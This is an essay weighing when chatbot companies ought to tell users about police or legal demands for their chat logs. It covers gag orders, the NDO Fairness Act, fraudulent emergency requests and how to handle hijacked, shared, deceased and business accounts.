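A company should normally tell the user about a legal demand before it hands anything over. It has a good reason to wait if an immediate message would endanger someone, seriously damage an investigation or reach the wrong person. Almost all of these reasons expire, so they justify a delay far more often than permanent silence. Outside emergencies, a judge should decide whether the police need that delay, because the officer who wants secrecy isn't impartial and the company knows too little about the case.

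### What only the user knows

One argument for notice is that a legal demand can be wrong for reasons only the user knows, and users can't object to a demand they haven't heard of. If so, a company that stays silent prevents objections that nobody else could make.

Zachary McCoy, a restaurant worker in Gainesville, Florida, objected to a police demand for his Google data. In January 2020 Google emailed him that the local police wanted data from his account and that he had seven days to go to court, according to Techdirt's *Florida PD's Reverse Warrant Leads To Innocent Man Being Targeted* (2020). The case number in the email led him to a police report on the burglary of an elderly woman's home ten months earlier. He lived less than a mile from her, according to Sophos' *Google data puts innocent man at the scene of a crime*. His lawyer found out that the police had used a geofence warrant,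 and the authorities withdrew it. Courts seldom hear objections to a warrant before it is carried out, but a lawyer who knows about one can still get the authorities to drop it.

Some legal objections also belong to the user, such as the executive privilege that Donald Trump had no chance to claim before X Corp. handed over his messages. An ordinary ChatGPT user preparing a lawsuit is in a similar position, because OpenAI doesn't know which chats she wrote for the case.

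The argument for telling the user is stronger for chat logs than for email. An email's recipient can explain what the sender meant or tell the sender that the police have been asking questions, but nobody else takes part in a chatbot conversation. If a novelist asks which poisons are hard to detect and never mentions the novel, only she can explain why she asked.

### Errors that nobody corrects

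Courts correct unlawful demands mainly when someone objects, and under a gag order only the provider can object. Secrecy therefore makes unlawful demands more likely to survive. People on both sides of American politics accept this argument. Baker, in *Coalition Letter in Support of the NDO Fairness Act*, wrote on behalf of conservative and free-market groups that people who never learn of a search can't contest it. The Democratic senator Chris Coons said that "we can only assert that right if we know our privacy has been violated", according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Senators Lee, Coons Introduce Bipartisan NDO Fairness Act*.

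Providers do object, as LinkedIn did for the journalists. But according to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, the Justice Department's Criminal Division won't engage with a provider's objections until the provider goes to court, and then withdraws the demand before the judge can rule. Sealed filings and gag orders hide the flaw in the demand, so the next provider to receive a similar one learns nothing from the dispute.

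Notifying users wouldn't fully solve this, since Homeland Security also withdrew most of the subpoenas that users are known to have challenged. But those users could talk to reporters, and a gagged provider can't. The timing of notice also matters less for this purpose, because someone who learns of a search a year later can still complain to a court or a legislator. The argument therefore counts heavily against permanent silence but only slightly against delay.

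When a demand for chat logs is kept secret from the user, often only the provider can object to it. Courts have ruled on few demands for chat logs, so each one kept secret is a missed chance to settle the law.

### The comparison with searching a home

Scott Fitzgerald, who sponsored the NDO Fairness Act, told the House that people used to learn of a search when an officer came to their office with a warrant, but have since moved their files from cabinets to the cloud (Congressional Record). He assumes that people are entitled to know when the police search their papers, even if a company stores them.

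Police have long obtained bank records without telling the customer, and a chat log is also a company's record. But people confide in chatbots, so EFF's comparison of chat logs to a handwritten diary seems closer.

The comparison with a home search fits chatbot conversations better than email. Police who find a letter in the recipient's house don't have to tell the sender, and they can get an email from its recipient in much the same way. A chat has no recipient unless a court treats the provider as one, so the nearest physical equivalent is a search of the writer's own desk.

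Comparing chat logs to papers kept at home supports less notice than companies promise in some cases. Police don't announce a house search a week ahead, so for a warrant the comparison supports telling the user on the day the police get the data. Someone who receives a subpoena for her own papers has time to object before producing them, so the equivalent when a chatbot company is subpoenaed is to tell the user before handing over the logs. Anthropic goes further and asks agencies to approach the customer directly where possible, which would restore the older practice of seeking papers from their owner.

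### The promise itself

The last argument is that users chose a service partly because the company promised to notify them, so silence beyond the stated exceptions cheats them. Most chatbot users probably didn't choose this way, since many don't know that anyone can demand their chats. But some people read the policies, and the company can't tell who has, so it has to keep its promise to everyone.

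This argument gives companies a good reason to keep a promise of notice but no reason to make one. Anthropic could satisfy it with a late email because its promise doesn't mention timing, and any company could avoid it by rewriting its policy for future users. The reason to promise notice has to come from the other three arguments.

### Danger, flight and undercover work

Seven American law enforcement groups defended gag orders in a letter to House leaders, which the National Sheriffs' Association (2026) published. They called the orders "a routine and essential investigative tool" and opposed the NDO Fairness Act in its current form. They warned that early notice can make whole drug or terrorist networks "go dark" and can alert someone who abuses children before investigators have found the other victims.

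Danger to a victim or witness is the most serious of these reasons. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to find the shelter where his wife is staying, and the police get a warrant for his chats because she reported him. An email from the company could tell him that she went to the police. But this danger usually ends, for instance when the police arrest him or move her, so it justifies waiting only until then. *NDO Fairness Act*, an undated summary by the Office of Senator Chris Coons of an earlier version of the bill, lists an endorsement from RAINN, the national organization for victims of sexual violence. At least one victims' group therefore accepted time limits on secrecy.

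The risk that a suspect will flee is a weaker reason for silence, because many suspects already know about the investigation. If the Ohio detective has questioned Nora, the imaginary ChatGPT user, about the warehouse fire, an email from OpenAI gives her little new reason to run. If she doesn't know that he suspects her, a few weeks of silence may give him time to decide whether to arrest her.

A company has a better reason not to tell the user when doing so could expose an undercover agent. Jamie Raskin, who supported the NDO Fairness Act, agreed that immediate notice might put an undercover agent in direct danger. In the Maine case, a copy of the warrant could have exposed the agent who had chatted with the suspect, because the warrant relied on prompts from that chat. But the risk falls once the operation is over, and a judge can let the company leave out passages that identify the agent.

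Police also argue that a warned suspect will destroy evidence. This is a poor argument for secrecy once the provider has copied the log, as the timeline of Nora's deleted chat showed, but a better one when there is evidence elsewhere.

Microsoft and the police groups disagree less than their language suggests. Microsoft accepts temporary secrecy in cases of child exploitation, terrorism or other violent crime, and cyberattacks by foreign states, and when there is clear evidence that telling the user would jeopardize a sensitive investigation. The police groups complained about hurdles and delays but did not defend secrecy orders that never end. The two sides mainly disagree about how much an investigator should have to prove at the start, when the investigator knows least.

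### Hijacked and shared accounts

An email to a hijacked account may reach only the hijacker. This is a reason to use another channel, such as a phone number the owner gave before the takeover, or to wait until the owner has the account back. It isn't a reason to leave the owner uninformed, since the owner is probably a victim.

Shared accounts make the decision harder. A couple may share one ChatGPT subscription, and the company can't tell which of them typed a question about divorce lawyers. A full notice might reveal one partner's secrets to the other. The company could send a short message mentioning only that a legal demand concerns the account, and give the details on request. Even the short message may start an argument at home, but both people have an interest in knowing that the police may read what they wrote.

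### Cost, fake notices and false reassurance

Cost is currently a poor reason not to notify users. Going by the figures in its report, OpenAI disclosed data from at most 392 accounts in the second half of 2025. If each notice took an hour, notifying all of those users would take one lawyer about ten weeks. OpenAI also reserves the right to ask governments to reimburse what it spends on their demands. Challenging a demand costs more than sending a notice, but the user usually pays for the challenge.

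Fraudsters could imitate these notices. A message saying that the police want your private chats, with a link for objecting, would frighten many people into clicking. Companies can reduce the risk by also showing the notice inside the account and by including details that the user can check independently. McCoy, for example, could look up his case number on the police website. If companies never sent notices, users could dismiss fake ones more easily, but they would lose the real warnings.

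A promise of notice can also falsely reassure users. A user who hears nothing may conclude that nobody has asked for her chats, when a gag order may have kept the company from telling her. The company should therefore state the exceptions next to the promise and publish how many users it has not yet told about demands for their chats. Users who knew that number would conclude less from hearing nothing, and would still be better off than with a company that promised no notice.

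### Impostors who pose as police

Some demands come from criminals posing as police. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a warning to companies, describes criminals who break into government email accounts and use them to send fake emergency requests. One offered to teach the method for $100. Another sent PayPal a forged international request about child trafficking, with a case number, but PayPal refused it.

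Other companies have been less careful. EFF describes an impostor whose fake warrant lacked a form his state requires, named an officer who didn't exist, and came from a Proton Mail account. Apple, Google, Meta and Twitter have all fallen for fraudulent legal requests, and some of the fraudsters used the data to extort sexual images from women and minors, according to Engadget's *Hackers are reportedly using emergency data requests to extort women and minors*. A hacker called Exempt told Wired that his group had made as many as 500 such requests and earned more than $18,000 in one month, according to TechSpot. He had reason to boast, so those numbers may be too high.

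AI companies face the same risk. The company Kodex runs OpenAI's portal for government demands. In March 2026, someone was advertising access to Kodex for $2,000 and American police email accounts for $1,000 each, according to *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access* (Miller-Osborn, 2026). The advertisement doesn't prove that the access worked, but if it did, a stalker could submit a demand that appeared to come from a real police department.

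Notifying the user can expose such a fraud. She can phone the police department, which will have no record of the demand, a check the company's staff may not think to make. She may also know who would want to find her. Notice before disclosure can stop the fraud, and notice afterwards still lets her move, change her number or go to the real police.

But fraudsters favor emergency requests, which OpenAI's promises of prior and delayed notice may not cover. A stalker with a convincing story about a kidnapping could get a woman's address without her finding out. OpenAI seldom disclosed data in response to these requests in late 2025, but it now receives more of them, and a mistaken disclosure could be fatal.

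The FBI advises companies to contact both the sender of a suspicious request and the authority behind it. Companies should call a number they have found themselves, because a reply to a hacked email address reaches the hacker. They should also notify the user after every emergency disclosure, as soon as the danger has passed, and could adopt California's deadline of three court days.

### When the police simply ask for silence

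Some officers ask for secrecy without going to a judge. According to a Rhode Island Judiciary opinion, police in Woonsocket sent Verizon an administrative subpoena in 2014 directing it not to notify the subscriber "since it would interfere with an ongoing criminal investigation". The police were investigating child sexual abuse images, so a judge would very likely have agreed to secrecy. But police could use the same wording in any investigation, and an impostor could copy it.

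*Judge, Jury… Service Provider?* (Remy, Hansen and colleagues, 2022), a paper for prosecutors, criticizes technology companies for sometimes resisting search warrants, which bind their recipients once a judge has signed them. A company shouldn't overrule a judge, but by the same reasoning, an officer shouldn't be able to impose secrecy without a judge's order. Reform Government Surveillance, a coalition of technology companies, also supports this in *RGS Applauds Third Passage of the NDO Fairness Act* (2026), which praises the bill for requiring judicial review before secrecy.

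A company may still be justified in briefly honoring an agency's request not to tell the user, since a judge may not be available at once to issue a gag order. Meta's handling of the Homeland Security subpoenas about the accounts in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, is an example. According to EFF, Meta told the agency on September 19, 2025, eight days after the subpoenas, that the agency lacked the statutory authority to demand the records. Meta later said that it planned to notify the users because there was no gag order, which gave the agency a chance to seek one in court. Meta notified the users on October 3 and gave them ten days to object. The delay did them little harm because Meta withheld their data in the meantime.

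If an officer asks, a company can justifiably wait a few days to tell the user, as long as it also withholds the data during that time. An officer who needs the data at once should have to show an emergency or get a gag order. Otherwise a request alone could take away the user's only chance to object before disclosure.

But when Meta told the users that it would comply unless they went to court, it apparently didn't mention that it doubted the subpoenas were lawful, which is what their lawyers would most have wanted to know. Ten days is also short for someone who has to find a lawyer first. In an open letter to technology companies, EFF and the ACLU of Northern California pointed out that not everyone can afford one at a moment's notice. The California Legislature has considered a bill, SB 957, that would make social media companies notify users of certain federal administrative subpoenas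 and give them 30 days to respond. The bill might not cover chatbot companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic could still adopt the same period.

### How long silence may last

Silence should last only as long as the reason for it. A company should tell the owner of a hijacked account once the owner is back in control, and a judge should lift a gag order that protects an undercover agent once the agent is safe. But the company or the judge may not find out that the reason has gone. The House version of the NDO Fairness Act would require the government to inform the court within 14 days if the need for secrecy changed materially, but some prosecutors would forget, so an end date is still necessary.

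A shorter limit means more paperwork. The table shows how many orders prosecutors would need to keep one two-year investigation secret throughout.

| Rule | Longest single period | Orders needed for two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 version of the NDO Fairness Act | 30 days | 25 |
| 2026 House bill, most cases | 90 days | 9 |
| Justice Department's current policy | 3 years | 1 |
| Present statute | No limit | 1 |

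Under the 30-day limit that EFF supported in 2022, a judge would have to review the case about once a month. That seems excessive for a complicated fraud investigation, and judges who see the same request 25 times may stop reading it closely. A single three-year order leaves the user uninformed long after many investigations have ended. Ninety days seems a reasonable compromise. The House bill's one-year limit for child exploitation cases is also defensible, because finding other victims can take a long time.

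Companies can record the date each gag order expires and write to the user the next day, without waiting for Congress to act. If an order has no end date, they can ask the court once a year to lift it.

### Seven cases

| Case | When should notice come? | Who should decide on a delay? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency request about a credible threat to life | After disclosure, once the danger has passed | The company, then a judge if the police want longer | Waiting for an objection could cost a life |
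| Child exploitation warrant with a gag order | After disclosure, when the order ends | A judge | Early notice could stop investigators from finding other victims |
| Administrative subpoena for a government critic's name | Before, ideally by 30 days | Only a judge | No judge has reviewed the demand, and the critic can't become anonymous again |
| Subpoena from a spouse in a divorce | Before, with time to object | Only a judge | There is usually no secret investigation to protect |
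| Warrant for a hijacked account | Before if the company can safely reach the owner, otherwise after the owner regains control | The company | A message to the account may reach the hijacker |
| Demand for a dead user's chats | Before, to the executor if there is one, otherwise never | A judge | The user can't object, but someone may represent the estate |
| Warrant for an employee's business account | Before, to the employer, who should tell the employee | A judge | The employer controls the account, but the employee wrote the prompts |

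In an emergency, the person in danger may be the user. If a man tells ChatGPT that he plans to kill himself and the police use the log to find him, an automated email the next morning would be a terrible way to tell him. The company should wait until he is safe, then tell him that it shared the log and explain why. If it never tells him, he may go on confiding in a service that he wrongly believes is private.

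In a divorce, notice matters most if one spouse is violent. An abusive husband might subpoena the IP addresses from which his wife logs in so that he can work out where she lives. She would have an urgent reason to ask a court to block the subpoena, and the company wouldn't know that she was hiding from him. Otherwise, notice seems less important, since the spouses already know about the lawsuit and OpenAI may object if the spouse's lawyer hasn't asked the user for the logs first.

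The user's death is the clearest case in which a company may never tell anyone. Writing to the next of kin can go wrong. Adrian Pina was accused of murdering the brother whose messages he wanted, so in such a case the company could be notifying the defendant or his family. It is safer to contact only an executor or someone a court has appointed. Other people in the log may have more at stake than the estate does, but the company often can't identify them. The judge should consider their privacy before releasing anything to the public.

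Business accounts are the hardest case. Telling an employer that an employee is a suspect could cost an innocent person their job. If the employer is the suspect, telling it would defeat the investigation, so a judge should order secrecy or let the AI company tell a lawyer for the business. In other cases the AI company can tell the business, but it may not know who typed the prompts or have the right to contact them. Its business contracts could require the customer to notify the employee before handing over any chats, unless a court forbids it.
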